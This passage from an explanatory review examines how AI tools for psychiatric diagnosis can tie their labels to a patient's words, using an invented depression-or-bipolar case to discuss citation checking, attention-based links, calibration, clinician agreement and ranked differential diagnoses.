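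Software is also more likely to miss a statement like number 7, because the patient never uses the word "mania". Patients describing their own past rarely use the technical term. *EarlyDx* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested language models on the records available when emergency patients entered hospital. Without training on such cases, the models recovered 37 to 65% of the diagnoses that appeared word for word in the record, but only 3 to 31% of those they had to infer. Training on similar cases raised the rate for inferred diagnoses to 56%. These were emergency diagnoses, mostly of physical illness, so the figures don't apply directly to mental health.

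One simple aid is to list the statements that nothing in the record links to. For the invented patient, the list would contain only statements 6, 7 and 8, which are the ones the clinician needs to see. But a real interview would leave hundreds of unlinked lines, many of them small talk, and any program that sorted them could again discard the wrong one.

Having a second program check each finding can raise precision by removing false findings, but it helps less with omissions because it cannot add a finding that was never proposed. Fu and colleagues use a separate model to check whether the original recording supports each proposed observation. On segments that people had also labelled, the system's labels for behaviours such as long pauses or a lowered head agreed with the human consensus 91% of the time.

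### Answers with tags and quotations

The easiest way to get evidence links is to ask a language model for them. *A Dataset for Addressing Patient's Information Needs related to Clinical Course* (2025) describes three ways to do this: the model cites while it writes, adds citations to a finished answer, or receives a fixed set of passages and answers only from those.

Ozgun, Donatelli and colleagues (2025), in *Trustworthy AI Psychotherapy*, had the model cite as it wrote. Their system, DSM5AgentFlow, uses three language-model programs. One acts as a therapist and works through a 23-item symptom questionnaire with a second, which plays a client with an assigned disorder. The third, the diagnostician, receives the transcript, retrieves the five most relevant passages of the DSM-5, and writes a diagnosis with reasons, placing tags around symptoms and quotations. The researchers generated 2,000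 conversations with each of four models. The best, Qwen-QWQ, named the assigned disorder 70% of the time. The models often confused bipolar disorder with depression.

To see how well a clinician could audit the reasons, Ozgun and colleagues chose one transcript per model at random and counted signs of transparency in the diagnostician's answer:

| Model | Symptom tags | Quotation tags | Cites DSM-5 criteria | Numbered steps |
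|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-Saba | 7 | 2 | Yes (A to E) | No |
| Qwen-QWQ | 11 | 4 | Yes (A to E) | Yes |
| Llama-4 | 4 | 0 | No | No |
| GPT-4.1-Nano | 29 | 0 | No | No |

These counts are weak evidence because they come from one transcript per model, each of a different client, so a difference between rows may reflect the case as much as the model. More seriously, the researchers counted the tags without checking them, so a tag around an invented symptom adds as much to the total as a tag around a real one. GPT-4.1-Nano has the most symptom tags but no quotations, which leaves a reader with 29 claims and none of the client's words to check them against.

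Even the answer that Ozgun and colleagues present as ideal relies on a test result without showing its source. Qwen-QWQ diagnosed a psychotic disorder and ruled out drugs as the cause because of a normal toxicology panel. The answer links that claim to a DSM-5 criterion, but the printed example has no tag or quotation for the test result itself. A symptom questionnaire would not usually include one. The result may have been in the conversation, or the model may have made it up, and a clinician would have to search the transcript to find out.

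In *Verifiable by Construction*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) did check the citations. They asked fourteen models 222 questions about heart disease and diabetes, gave them the relevant sections of four clinical guidelines, and told them to attach a word-for-word quotation to every clinical claim. A program tested whether each quotation appeared in the cited section, and another language model judged whether the quotations supported the whole claim. The last column below also includes claims for which a further search of the same sections found the missing evidence.

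| Model | Claims with a genuine quotation | Claims fully supported by quotations | Fully supported after further search |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 99.1% | 78.3% | 92.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 98.3% | 75.6% | 92.7% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 100.0% | 73.5% | 92.2% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 98.0% | 37.1% | 85.1% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 56.5% | 24.9% | 38.6% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 36.3% | 13.2% | 29.3% |

Eleven of the fourteen models attached genuine quotations to at least 90% of their claims, so fabricated quotations are no longer the main problem with good models. The most common fault was a claim that included details missing from its quotation. Claude Opus 5, for example, wrote that a patient should start low-dose aspirin at 12 weeks of pregnancy and backed this with a passage that recommends aspirin but doesn't mention the week. Less often, a model changed "should" to "must" or applied advice for one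 group of patients to everyone.

The invented patient's report could contain the same kind of error. Suppose it reads "early waking nearly every day for five weeks" and links to "I wake at 4 am". The quotation is genuine and relevant, so a hurried reader may not notice that the frequency and duration come from statement 1, which is about mood.

The results after the further search are more encouraging. They suggest that the better models' claims were mostly supported, but that the models quoted too little. A clinician who has only the quotation still can't tell whether it is incomplete or the model invented a detail. Most models improved when Zhang and colleagues told them explicitly to support every point of a claim, but the gap remained.

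The test favoured the models in one respect, because the researchers had GPT-4o-mini write the questions from the guidelines, which therefore contained the answers. The judge was also a language model, though it agreed well with two human raters, both members of the research team, on 70 cases. The same rates may not hold for a psychiatric interview, where the patient's speech may be vague or contradictory. Rates measured elsewhere in medicine are no better. Zhang and colleagues cite SourceCheckup, a 2025 audit of the web pages that language models cite for medical questions, which found that at least half of the responses were not fully supported by those pages.

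Clinicians' own diagnoses often lack full support in the patient's record. Li and colleagues had a language model compare 242,729 diagnoses from emergency visits with the evidence on file at admission. The evidence fully supported 32.7% of them, partly supported 37.0% and did not support 30.4%. Many of the unsupported diagnoses probably weren't mistakes, because the evidence might have arrived later or been in another hospital's files. But a model trained on recorded diagnoses still learns many labels that nobody could trace to the input.

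### Links computed from attention

Instead of asking a model what it relied on, a program can compute links from the model's own numbers. Yan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *From Attribution to Abstention*, do this with a method called CLINTRACE. As a language model produces each new fragment of text, it computes *attention weights*, numbers that determine how strongly it draws on each earlier fragment at that step. Software normally discards these weights afterwards. CLINTRACE keeps them and turns them into links:

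1. It splits the source into sentences.
2. For each fragment of the summary, it averages the attention weights over all the places in the model that compute them.
3. It adds up the averages within each source sentence and assigns the fragment to the sentence with the highest total.
4. It links a summary sentence to every source sentence that has attracted at least a set share of its fragments.

Suppose the summary sentence "She sleeps badly and is tired" has ten fragments, with five assigned to statement 3, four to statement 4 and one to statement 1. If the required share is 0.3, the sentence is linked to statements 3 and 4. The same totals give a score for how well the source supports the sentence. The score is high when a few source passages get most of the attention, but if attention is thinly spread, the model may be inventing content.

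Yan and colleagues tested CLINTRACE on summaries of online consultations between doctors and patients and on radiology reports, using two small models. On the text consultations, its links reached an F1 of 0.88 with Qwen3-8B, a general model, and 0.94 with HuatuoGPT-Vision-7B, which has medical training. When the researchers asked the same models to cite their own sources, they scored 0.34 and 0.42, compared with 0.31 and 0.30 for random links. Zhang and colleagues got far better results from self-citation, probably in part because their models were much larger, but the two studies also measured different things.

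Despite high F1 scores, only about 60% of the summary sentences from the consultations had exactly the right set of links. The rest had at least one missing or extra link. Correct links did not guarantee a correct sentence either. The source fully supported only 63% of HuatuoGPT's sentences with correct links, compared with 42% of the others.

The support score helps flag unsupported sentences, at least with the medical model, HuatuoGPT. The source fully supported 61.7% of HuatuoGPT's summary sentences. Withholding the fifth with the lowest scores raised that to 72.6%, but more than one in four of the remaining sentences still contained a detail the source didn't support. The score was much less useful with Qwen3-8B, where a simple comparison of wording between summary and source detected unsupported sentences better.

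All these figures depend on another language model, Claude Opus 4.6, which the researchers used to determine the correct links and which sentences had support. They checked 100 of its decisions by hand. They also warn that attention is "correlational, not causal", so a fragment may draw heavily on a passage that makes no difference to the result. An ablation test would still be needed to find out whether statement 3 mattered. In practice, a hospital that rents a commercial model over the internet usually has no access to its attention weights.

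Like tags, attention-based links can't show what a summary leaves out, because they start from the summary's sentences. If the summary omits what the patient said about last spring, no link will lead to it.

### Labels computed from findings

In a rule-based design, the software first extracts findings and then computes the label from them alone, which is the two-stage structure that the TIFU framework recommends. If the insomnia finding is removed, the invented patient no longer gets the label. Nobody needs an experiment to establish that the finding mattered, because the program cannot assign the label without it.

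*Improving the Generalizability of Depression Detection by Leveraging Clinical Questionnaires* (2022) describes a step towards tracing a label to what the patient said. Its system reads a person's posts in chronological order. One part checks each post for the symptoms in the PHQ-9, a questionnaire whose nine questions follow the nine DSM-5 symptoms of depression. A second part uses only the results of those checks to predict whether the person is depressed.

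The researchers trained the symptom detectors first, then froze them while training the second part. Otherwise, the detectors would also have been adjusted to predict the final label, and the "insomnia" detector might have come to detect anything that depressed people tend to write while still being called "insomnia". The second part learns how to weigh symptoms across a run of consecutive posts, loosely imitating the questionnaire's two-week period, rather than applying the manual's rule. A clinician could therefore see what went into the label but couldn't redo the calculation by counting symptoms.

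In *Leveraging Evidence-Guided LLMs to Enhance Trustworthy Depression Diagnosis*, Yuan, Tamo and colleagues (2025) kept the manual's rule but had a language model apply it. In their method, Evidence-Guided Diagnostic Reasoning, the model extracts the symptoms from a dialogue, picks three candidate disorders from a network of facts drawn from the DSM-5, checks the criteria, checks the exclusions, and reaches a conclusion. Although these steps resemble a rule-based design, one model writes them all, so nothing forces the conclusion to follow from the earlier steps.

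On 1,339 dialogues between clinicians and patients, the method raised the accuracy of OpenBioLLM, a medical model, from 0.31 with a direct request to 0.76. Gemini's accuracy rose from 0.79 to 0.88, and MedLlama's only from 0.65 to 0.68. Accuracy here means agreement with labels that GPT-4o-mini produced by applying the DSM-5 criteria to experts' symptom annotations, so a mistake that both models made would count as correct. Yuan and colleagues also tested the method on 235 dialogues with authoritative labels, where Claude's accuracy rose from 0.57 to 0.69, but those patients had conditions such as asthma and pneumonia.

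The study also proposes a way to score the written reasoning. A language model splits the reasoning into separate claims. Each claim i gets a value c for its relation to the DSM-5: 2 if the manual supports it, 1 if it goes somewhat beyond the manual, 0 if nothing in the manual matches, and −1 if it contradicts the manual. A second value, m, measures how closely the claim resembles the matching entries. The knowledge attribution score (KAS) combines them:

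KAS = 1 / (1 + e^(−Σ cᵢmᵢ))

Separately, a logic consistency score (LCS) runs from 0, for reasoning that contradicts the DSM-5, to 3, for correct logic and a correct conclusion. The overall diagnosis confidence score (DCS) is a weighted average, with a weight λ between 0 and 1:

DCS = λ × KAS + (1 − λ) × LCS / 3

Correct diagnoses got higher scores than incorrect ones in the study, but the first formula is lenient. In an invented example, five claims that the manual supports, each with m = 0.8, contribute a total of 8 and give a KAS of 0.9997. Adding a sixth claim that contradicts the manual, also with m = 0.8, lowers the KAS only to 0.9993. Reasoning in which no claim matches the manual still scores 0.5.

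A bigger limitation for an audit is that the KAS compares claims with the manual, not with the transcript. "Early waking is a symptom of depression" is true whether or not this patient wakes early. The logic score doesn't check the transcript either, because it applies the DSM-5 rules to the model's written reasoning. Reasoning that covers statements 1 to 5 but leaves out statement 7 can still be consistent and score close to 1.

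An explicit rule handles that omission better if it gives each of the manual's conditions a value of "yes", "no" or "not established" and links every "yes" or "no" to what the patient said. Statements 1 to 5 meet the conditions for symptom count, core symptom and two-week duration, if the clinician accepts that the symptoms occurred together. Four conditions are "not established": distress or impairment, and the absence of a medical or substance-related cause, of a psychotic disorder that explains the episode better, and of past mania or hypomania. The program should therefore return "symptom count met, four conditions open" and name the four, rather than return "major depressive disorder". Even if the software misses statement 7, the entry for past mania stays "not established", and the clinician can see that she has to ask about it. Tags and attention weights don't mark missing information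 in this way. The protection is lost if the developer counts "not established" as "no", which is tempting because it gives many more patients a definite label.

The rule guarantees only the last step, from findings to label. If the language model that extracts the findings receives the whole transcript, signs of depression in some passages may lead it to list more symptoms than the patient reported. It could infer poor sleep from "I am tired all day" and cite statement 3 as the source. Giving the model one passage at a time would limit this, but it would also separate an answer like "Yes" from its question. A developer can test for this problem by deleting statement 3 and running the extraction again. If the record still lists early waking, the finding didn't depend on the passage it cites.

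## When is the cited evidence too weak for the label?

Even a genuine quotation may not support the claim linked to it. Suppose a patient says, "I cannot follow a page of a book," and never mentions her job. Her statement is good evidence of poor concentration, but much weaker evidence that she can no longer do her job.

Cited evidence is weakest for labels that describe states only the person can report. A friend's message offering help is evidence of the offer, but software that reads the message still has to guess whether the person felt helped.

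### Predicting questionnaire answers from private messages

Ding, Zelazny and colleagues tested guesses of this kind in *Seeing Is Not Knowing* (2026). Eighty adolescents from a larger study of depression and suicide risk donated their Instagram direct messages, about 2.41 million in all, and completed eight questionnaires about the past month. Ten language models then predicted each person's answers from that month's messages.

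The researchers tried four ways of supplying the evidence. In the most successful, a model first wrote search phrases in the language of ordinary chat, such as a template for someone who went to bed but was still awake at a certain time. The software retrieved the passages that matched best, and the model predicted a score from them. For each prediction, the researchers calculated how close it was:

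closeness = 1 − |predicted score − reported score| / width of the scale

They also checked whether the predicted and reported scores fell in the same quarter of the scale, and whether people with higher predicted scores had reported higher scores (the correlation, from −1 to 1). The last column below divides the spread of the predictions by the spread of the real answers, so 0.5 means the predictions varied half as much.

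| Questionnaire | Closeness | Same quarter | Correlation | Relative spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negative experiences with peers | 91.6% | 90.4% | 0.27 | 1.10 |
| Talking about mental health | 82.0% | 50.7% | 0.38 | 0.92 |
| Discrimination | 87.2% | 61.0% | 0.31 | 0.95 |
| Supportive messages received | 69.4% | 26.1% | −0.22 | 0.58 |
| Problematic internet use | 74.0% | 35.8% | −0.23 | 0.55 |
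| Sleep disturbance | 73.9% | 29.5% | 0.05 | 0.74 |
| Comparing oneself with others | 83.3% | 51.4% | −0.14 | 0.45 |
| Belonging | 76.1% | 30.6% | 0.05 | 0.50 |

Only the first three questionnaires have a clearly positive correlation. They mostly concern events that can happen in the messages, such as a peer sending an insult or the participant telling a friend about self-harm. The other five depend more on how people see their own experience.

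Even the better results are modest. A correlation of 0.38 means that the predictions account for about 14% of the variation in the reported scores. The 90% figure for peer experiences comes with a correlation of only 0.27, so it probably means that most participants scored in the same quarter of the scale. A model could then do well by giving everyone a similar score.

### Close scores that do not tell people apart

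The models' predictions of how much people compare themselves with others were 83% close on average, but their correlation with the actual scores was slightly negative. An invented example shows how this can happen. Five people score 2, 4, 5, 6 and 8 on a scale from 0 to 10. A program that predicts 5 for everyone is off by 1.6 points on average, which makes it 84% close, but it doesn't help a clinic decide whom to see first. Another program predicts 5.5, 5.2, 5, 4.8 and 4.5 for the same people, which is 81% close but ranks them in reverse order.

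When the evidence is uninformative, a guess near the middle of the scale is a safe choice because it is seldom very wrong. Such guesses are least accurate for people at the ends of the scale, including the most distressed. For belonging and for comparison with others, the models' predictions had at most half the spread of the real scores.

Ding and colleagues therefore also report the concordance correlation coefficient (CCC), which penalises this. With p for the predicted scores and r for the reported ones, it is

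CCC = 2 × cov(p, r) / (var(p) + var(r) + (mean of p − mean of r)²)

where var measures how much a set of scores varies and cov how far the two sets vary together. A perfect set of predictions has a CCC of 1. The program that always predicts 5 gets 0, and the one with the reversed order gets −0.33. In the study, the CCC was between 0.20 and 0.35 for the first three questionnaires and between −0.12 and 0.04 for the other five.

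### Support offered and support felt

Ding and colleagues analysed 204 reasoning traces, the rationales that the models wrote before predicting, to see how the models went wrong. Half came from predictions with smaller errors and half from predictions with larger ones. The traces may not reflect how the models reached their predictions, but they show how the models justified them.

In the accurate traces, the models kept track of who did what to whom. One model left out an insult because it was aimed at someone else. In an inaccurate trace, a model combined several mentions of suicidal thoughts with the participant's replies to friends who were struggling. It predicted 3.5 out of 4 for talking about mental health, but the participant had reported 0.

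Offers of emotional support made up 32% of the evidence the models cited about supportive messages. In one case, a model found that friends had listened and offered practical help, and predicted a score of 3.8 out of 4, but the participant's score was 0. Ding and colleagues conclude that the models mistook offers of support for evidence that the participant felt supported.

That reading is plausible, but this questionnaire is an imperfect test of it because the scores are partly a count of messages. Its items ask how often a friend posted or messaged, for instance to show that "they were really trying to help me". A participant who scored 0 may have felt unsupported, or may have forgotten the messages or not counted them as help. The belonging questionnaire is a better test because it asks about a feeling. On that questionnaire, a model treated affectionate emojis and shared activities as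 proof of closeness and predicted the maximum score of 7 for someone who had reported 2.

The models also made the opposite mistake of treating a lack of evidence for a problem as evidence that the participant didn't have it. One model searched for any statement that social media made the participant anxious or kept her from other activities. It found none and predicted 0 for problematic internet use, but she had reported 3.33 out of 4. Silence is informative only if the person would probably have mentioned the problem if she had it. Suppose that 95% of teenagers with the problem and 99% of those without it never write about it to friends. Finding no such message then multiplies the odds of the problem by 0.95/0.99, or about 0.96, so the odds barely change.

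Chat-style search phrases did not solve this problem. They brought the predictions closer on seven of the eight questionnaires, but on the one about supportive messages, closeness fell from 72.7% to 69.4%. Finding more offers of help, even relevant ones, does not show how the participant received them.

The instructions allowed the models to return an empty answer when the evidence was insufficient. But the researchers ran each prediction five times, discarded empty answers as invalid and took the median of the rest. If two of the five answers were empty, the final prediction was the median of the other three. This is a reasonable way to measure prediction, but a clinician would want to know about the two empty answers.

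### Rationales that claim too much

*MIRAMIND* (Xiao, Yang and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "restraint failure" for a judgment stronger than its evidence allows. It lists four ways a judgment can go too far: specificity, certainty, severity and actionability. For the invented patient, the transcript supports "depressive symptoms" but not the more specific "major depressive disorder". Adding "definitely" overstates the certainty, and adding "severe" overstates the severity. "Start an antidepressant" turns the judgment into an action, which is risky if last spring's episode was mania.

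MIRAMIND is a set of tests made from 13 datasets. The tasks are to name the thinking error that a short statement contains, identify a condition or its severity from social media posts, choose counselling strategies, answer psychiatry questions, summarise systematic reviews and detect misleading claims in videos. Xiao and colleagues gave the tests to 20 language models and asked for a rationale with each answer.

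Models that did well on one task often did poorly on another. OpenAI's o4-mini, now an old model, scored 0.74 on the psychiatry questions but only 0.21 on choosing counselling strategies, though the two scores measure different things. When the models judged the severity of depression from a Reddit post, they matched the reference label in only 36 to 45% of cases. A single post is weak evidence for a severity level, and the reference labels for this task were approximate.

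The researchers then had GPT-5 mini score the rationales in a 5% sample. It gave each rationale 0 to 2 points each for avoiding needless terminology, having no superfluous steps, logical coherence and informativeness, and marked steps that were irrelevant or contradictory. Among correct answers, DeepSeek-R1 had the highest coherence score, 1.99, but also the largest share of contradictory steps, 8%, so even these measures don't agree well with each other.

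More importantly, none of them directly measures whether a claim is too strong. "The patient reports five symptoms of depression, including low mood, so she definitely has major depressive disorder" is short, plain and coherent. It could score close to full marks, although it ignores what happened last spring. Xiao and colleagues describe cases in which models relied on unsupported assumptions, but their scores don't measure how often models overstate a diagnosis. To measure that, experts would have to write down the strongest claim each input justifies, then count how often the models exceed it.

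Xiao and colleagues also trained a small model, Mindora, to give better rationales. It had the best average rank across the tests, and among correct answers 1.2% of its steps were irrelevant, compared with 5.6% for the model it started from. But they rewrote the training rationales to follow a single best path, without backtracking or self-correction. This suits an exam question with one right answer, but in a diagnosis the backtracking may contain reasoning about bipolar disorder that a clinician would want to read.

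### How often clinicians agree on the label

Since the reference answer for a psychiatric diagnosis is usually a clinician's opinion, its value depends on how far clinicians agree.

Researchers measure such agreement with kappa, which corrects for the agreement that would occur by chance:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of cases on which the two raters agree, and pₑ is the share on which they would agree if each assigned labels at random at their usual rates. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

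Suppose two clinicians see the same 100 patients and each diagnose depression in 30 of them. They agree that 15 patients have it and that 55 do not, so pₒ is 0.70. They would agree by chance on 0.3 × 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.58 of patients. Kappa is then 0.12/0.42, or about 0.29. The second clinician confirms only half of the first one's diagnoses of depression, even though they agree on 70% of patients.

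The correction can change a comparison considerably. Xiao and colleagues' automatic judge agreed with people on 86% of the scores for informativeness and 69% of those for superfluous steps, with a kappa of 0.48 for both.

Before the DSM-5 appeared, researchers tested its diagnoses at 11 academic centres in the United States and Canada. Two clinicians interviewed each patient separately, in their usual way and without knowing of any earlier diagnosis. *DSM-5 Field Trials in the United States and Canada, Part II* (2013) gives these results for adults:

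| Diagnosis | Kappa | 95% confidence interval | Sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Major depressive disorder | 0.28 | 0.20 to 0.35 | 4 |
| Generalised anxiety disorder | 0.20 | 0.02 to 0.36 | 1 |
| Post-traumatic stress disorder | 0.67 | 0.59 to 0.75 | 2 |

The researchers classed the first two values as "questionable" and the third as "very good". In Psychiatric News' *What We Learned From DSM-5 Field Trials*, defenders of the trials preferred the term "acceptable but low" for the group that included depression and generalised anxiety. Kappa also varied by site, from 0.13 to 0.42 for depression. For bipolar I disorder, which the invented patient may have, it was 0.73 at one centre and 0.27 at another.

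The values are low partly because many patients have several conditions at once. The researchers describe a clinician who finds full criteria for depression, anxiety, alcohol use disorder and post-traumatic stress disorder, while a colleague thinks post-traumatic stress disorder explains everything, so they disagree on the other three diagnoses. Patients with depression also differ greatly from one another, and they often reveal something new in a second interview.

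Agreement is much better when interviewers must ask the same questions. In *Test-retest reliability of the computer-assisted DIA-X-5 interview for mental disorders*, 60 people went through a standardised interview twice, and kappa was 0.77 for major depressive disorder and 0.71 for generalised anxiety disorder. These were lifetime diagnoses in a different group of people, so the comparison with the field trials is rough, but it suggests that clinicians disagree partly because they ask different questions. Agreement doesn't prove that a diagnosis is right, since a fixed interview can miss the same fact both times.

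These values matter for any model that learns from clinicians' labels. In the 100-patient example, a model that copied the first clinician perfectly would agree with the second on only 70 patients and find only half of the second clinician's cases of depression. A model that matches one clinician far more closely than a colleague could is suspect, because it may have learned that clinician's habits or how they word a note to justify a diagnosis.

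Some of the disagreement among clinicians is random, and a model can average it out over thousands of cases. The model might then become more consistent than any of the clinicians whose labels it learned from. Systematic differences remain, so if the clinicians at one hospital usually attribute low mood to trauma, a model trained there will do the same.

Developers can reduce the risk of labels that are too strong for their evidence by having at least two clinicians label each test case independently and by reporting where they differed. If the clinicians split evenly on patients similar to the one being assessed, a confident label of "major depressive disorder" is too strong, whatever passages the model cites.

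### Direct evidence, indirect evidence and missing information

Ding and colleagues suggest that a system should separate what it observed, what it inferred and what remains unestablished. For a clinical report, this means marking the evidence for each claim as direct, indirect or missing. Evidence is direct if the claim follows once the clinician accepts the patient's statement. It is indirect if the claim needs a further assumption, which the report should state. It is missing if nobody asked the question or did the test.

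| Claim | Evidence | What the transcript contains | What would help to settle it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low mood nearly every day for five weeks | Direct | Statement 1 | Nothing more, if the clinician accepts her account |
| Early waking over the same weeks | Indirect | Statement 3, which gives no dates | Asking when it began and how often it happens |
| Distress or impairment | Indirect | Loss of interest and poor concentration | Asking about work, home and friends |
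| Past manic episode | Indirect | Statement 7 | Asking about mood, energy, drugs and medicines |
| Thoughts of death | Missing | Nothing | Asking her |
| Thyroid disease | Missing | Only that nobody has tested for it | A blood test |

Whether evidence is direct depends on the claim as well as the source. The patient's own words are the best evidence of low mood, because the criterion concerns how she feels. For visible slowing, the DSM-5 requires that other people can observe it, so "I feel slowed down" is only indirect evidence. A clinician in the room could get better evidence by watching her. Direct evidence can also be wrong, because people forget and misjudge dates.

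Statement 8 is the easiest to misread. It is direct evidence only about whether a test was done, and the patient may be wrong about that, since a doctor could have run the test on a routine blood sample. The accurate entry is "not tested, according to the patient".

Ding and colleagues propose that a system check whether it has enough evidence before making a prediction, and otherwise decline or request what is missing. They have not yet tested this. Missing evidence should be easier to get in a clinic than from an archive of old messages, because the patient can answer questions and give a blood sample for a thyroid test.

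## How can a system keep other diagnoses in view?

A clinician looks for missing evidence only if she still has a diagnosis in mind that the evidence could support. She has a reason to ask about last spring if bipolar disorder is still a possibility, and a report that reads only "major depressive disorder" gives her none. A single label also hides how close the decision was. The model may have given depression a probability of 0.98, or 0.45 with bipolar disorder just behind at 0.40, and the clinician would see the same three words. (US guidance on medical software also deals separately with tools that give a single recommendation.)

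*Premature closure* is doctors' term for the error of stopping the search once one diagnosis fits. Statements 1 to 5 make this error more likely because they fit depression so well that the rest of the interview can seem unnecessary. *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (Miller, 2023) describes a study of trainee anaesthetists in which those who fixed on their first idea did badly, and those who kept an open mind about everything did little better. The trainees who made the best decisions jumped to a conclusion and then looked for evidence against it. So an early diagnosis does little harm as long as somebody tests it.

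### How often do language models settle too early?

The most direct psychiatric evidence comes from *MentalBench*, the set of synthetic cases built from the DSM-5. Some cases leave out the fact that would separate two diagnoses, so both fit equally well. Others include that fact, so only one diagnosis fits. Each case offers four options, and the model may choose one or more. It gets credit only if its selection is exactly right.

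| Model | Correct when two diagnoses fit | Correct when one fits |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 22.5% | 70.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 15.0% | 74.8% |
| GPT-5-mini | 9.0% | 77.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 35.2% | 59.8% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 52.5% | 9.2% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 55.4% | 2.5% |

The commercial models usually named one diagnosis even when the case supported two, while the open models kept a second diagnosis after the case had ruled it out. All the models did well on the clear cases when the instructions specified that exactly one answer was right, so they could mostly identify the best-fitting diagnosis but were poor at judging how many to report.

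These models date from 2025 or earlier, and the test may be slightly unfair to the commercial ones. The instruction "Choose one or more answers" doesn't say whether to list every diagnosis that could explain the case or only the disorders the patient has. Under the second reading, a model could defensibly pick the likelier of two rival diagnoses, but the clinician would then have no alternative to follow up.

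Evidence from general medicine supports the same conclusion. Jiang and colleagues review two relevant studies. In the first, Rao and colleagues tested 21 models on 29 standard cases. The models were strongest at the final diagnosis and weakest at early reasoning and at producing a differential diagnosis. They often settled on one diagnosis while others were still possible. In the second, McCoy and colleagues gave ten models 750 questions asking how much a new fact made a hypothesis more or less likely, on a scale from −2 to +2. The models chose the extremes too often and hardly used the middle.

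That second habit matters for the invented patient too. A model that rules out depression after reading statement 7 has also narrowed the diagnosis too early, because nobody has yet asked about her mood or what she was taking.

### A ranked differential with probabilities

A ranked differential lists the candidate diagnoses in order, with a probability for each. Bayes' theorem updates the list just as it updated the odds between two diagnoses. In the table below, which uses new invented numbers, we assume that the patient has exactly one of four conditions. The second column shows the probabilities before statement 7, and the third shows the chance that a patient with each condition would say something like it. Multiplying the two gives the fourth column, which adds up to 0.0935. Dividing each product by that total gives the new probabilities.

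| Diagnosis | Before statement 7 | Chance of statement 7 | Product | After statement 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Major depressive disorder | 0.70 | 0.02 | 0.0140 | 0.15 |
| Bipolar disorder | 0.15 | 0.50 | 0.0750 | 0.80 |
| Grief | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.0020 | 0.02 |
| Thyroid disease | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.0025 | 0.03 |

A list like this also helps the clinician choose the next question. The clinician could ask whether the patient's mood last spring was unusually high or irritable, with far more energy than usual, and without drugs or medicines that might explain it. Suppose 90% of the bipolar patients who report such a week would answer yes, compared with 10% of the others. A yes would then raise the probability of bipolar disorder to about 0.97, while a no would lower it to 0.31 and make depression the most likely diagnosis again, at 0.52.

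The thyroid test separates the leading diagnoses much less well than the question about last spring. Suppose the test is abnormal in 95% of patients whose symptoms come from thyroid disease and in 5% of the rest. A normal result, which is by far the more likely, would leave the probability of bipolar disorder at about 0.82. Even after an abnormal result, bipolar disorder would remain the most likely diagnosis, at 0.54 compared with 0.34 for thyroid disease. The patient should still have the blood test, because it is simple and can detect a treatable illness, but the clinician would learn almost nothing from a normal result about whether she has ever been manic.

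The diagnosis affects what the clinician prescribes. Antidepressants are a common treatment for major depressive disorder, but they can set off mania in bipolar disorder, which is more usually treated with lithium or another mood stabiliser. Thyroid disease needs treatment of the thyroid, and ordinary grief may need no medicine at all. The clinician therefore needs to see more than the top diagnosis. Before statement 7, depression led by a wide margin, but a 15% chance of bipolar disorder already justified a question about past highs, because asking takes a minute and the wrong prescription could put the patient through another spring like the last one.

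### Are the probabilities calibrated?

A system's probabilities are *calibrated* if they match how often its diagnoses are correct. If it gives 100 patients a 0.80 probability of bipolar disorder, about 80 of them should have it. If only 55 do, the system is overconfident, even if it ranks the diagnoses in a sensible order.

A common measure is the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the patient has the disorder and 0 if she doesn't. Lower scores are better. *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework* (Kornowicz, 2024) uses it to score people's estimates. An estimate of 0.80 for bipolar disorder scores 0.04 if the patient has it and 0.64 if she doesn't, so the measure penalizes confident mistakes heavily. Someone who always says 0.50 scores 0.25. The score mixes calibration with the ability to tell patients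 apart, so a developer should also group patients by stated probability and compare that probability with the share of each group who had the disorder.

The worked example gives probabilities to two decimal places, but they depend heavily on how many depressed patients would describe a week like the one in statement 7, which few clinicians could estimate with any confidence. Suppose the figure is 10% rather than 2%, perhaps because people exaggerate or remember badly. Bipolar disorder then comes out at 0.50 and depression at 0.47, which is a near tie instead of a clear lead for bipolar disorder.

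When a language model writes "80%", it may not have calculated a probability, since it generates the figure in the same way as the rest of the text. But Jiang and colleagues cite a working paper on simulated patients in which the models' stated confidence gave some indication of whether they were right.

Calibration in psychiatry, like accuracy, is usually checked against clinicians' diagnoses. A system that misses bipolar disorder as often as clinicians do can therefore look well calibrated.

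### A table of findings for and against

A table can show the same alternatives without numbers. For the invented patient it might look like this:

| Diagnosis | For | Against | Still unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Major depressive disorder | Statements 1 to 5 | Statement 7, if it describes mania or hypomania | Effect on her daily life |
| Bipolar disorder | Statement 7, with 1 to 5 as the present episode | Nothing so far | Mood, energy, drugs and medicines last spring |
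| Grief | Statement 6 and the timing | Low mood nearly every day, no interest in anything | Whether the feelings come in waves |
| Thyroid disease | Low mood and fatigue | Does little to explain statement 7 | Blood test |

Statements 1 to 5 appear in both of the top rows, so they don't help to choose between those two diagnoses. The table's weakness is that a reader may count the entries instead of weighing them. Five statements support depression and one points specifically to bipolar disorder, but with the invented numbers that one is about 23 times as likely if the patient has bipolar disorder as if she has any of the other three conditions. *Visual Evaluative AI* (2024) describes a tool that shows the positive and negative evidence for each of several skin cancer diagnoses, with such weights attached.

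Mohammadi and colleagues tested a psychiatric report of this kind. Their diagnostic program first records whether the interview contains enough information, then marks each piece of evidence as present, denied, unclear or unassessed. It compares the alternatives before filling in a final field with up to three diagnoses or none. The researchers put the evidence first because a language model's later text depends on what it has already written.

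On 81 simulated patients, the full system put the reference diagnosis first in 60.5% of cases and somewhere in its final list in 70.4%. The same model with simpler instructions scored 51.9% and 60.5%. Listing more than one diagnosis gave the full system a real but limited benefit. In eight of the 32 cases where its first diagnosis was wrong, the right one was lower in the list. In the 53 cases used during development, the final list averaged only 1.08 diagnoses, and those below first place added only one correct answer. Most of the differential is in the body of the report, which these scores don't measure.

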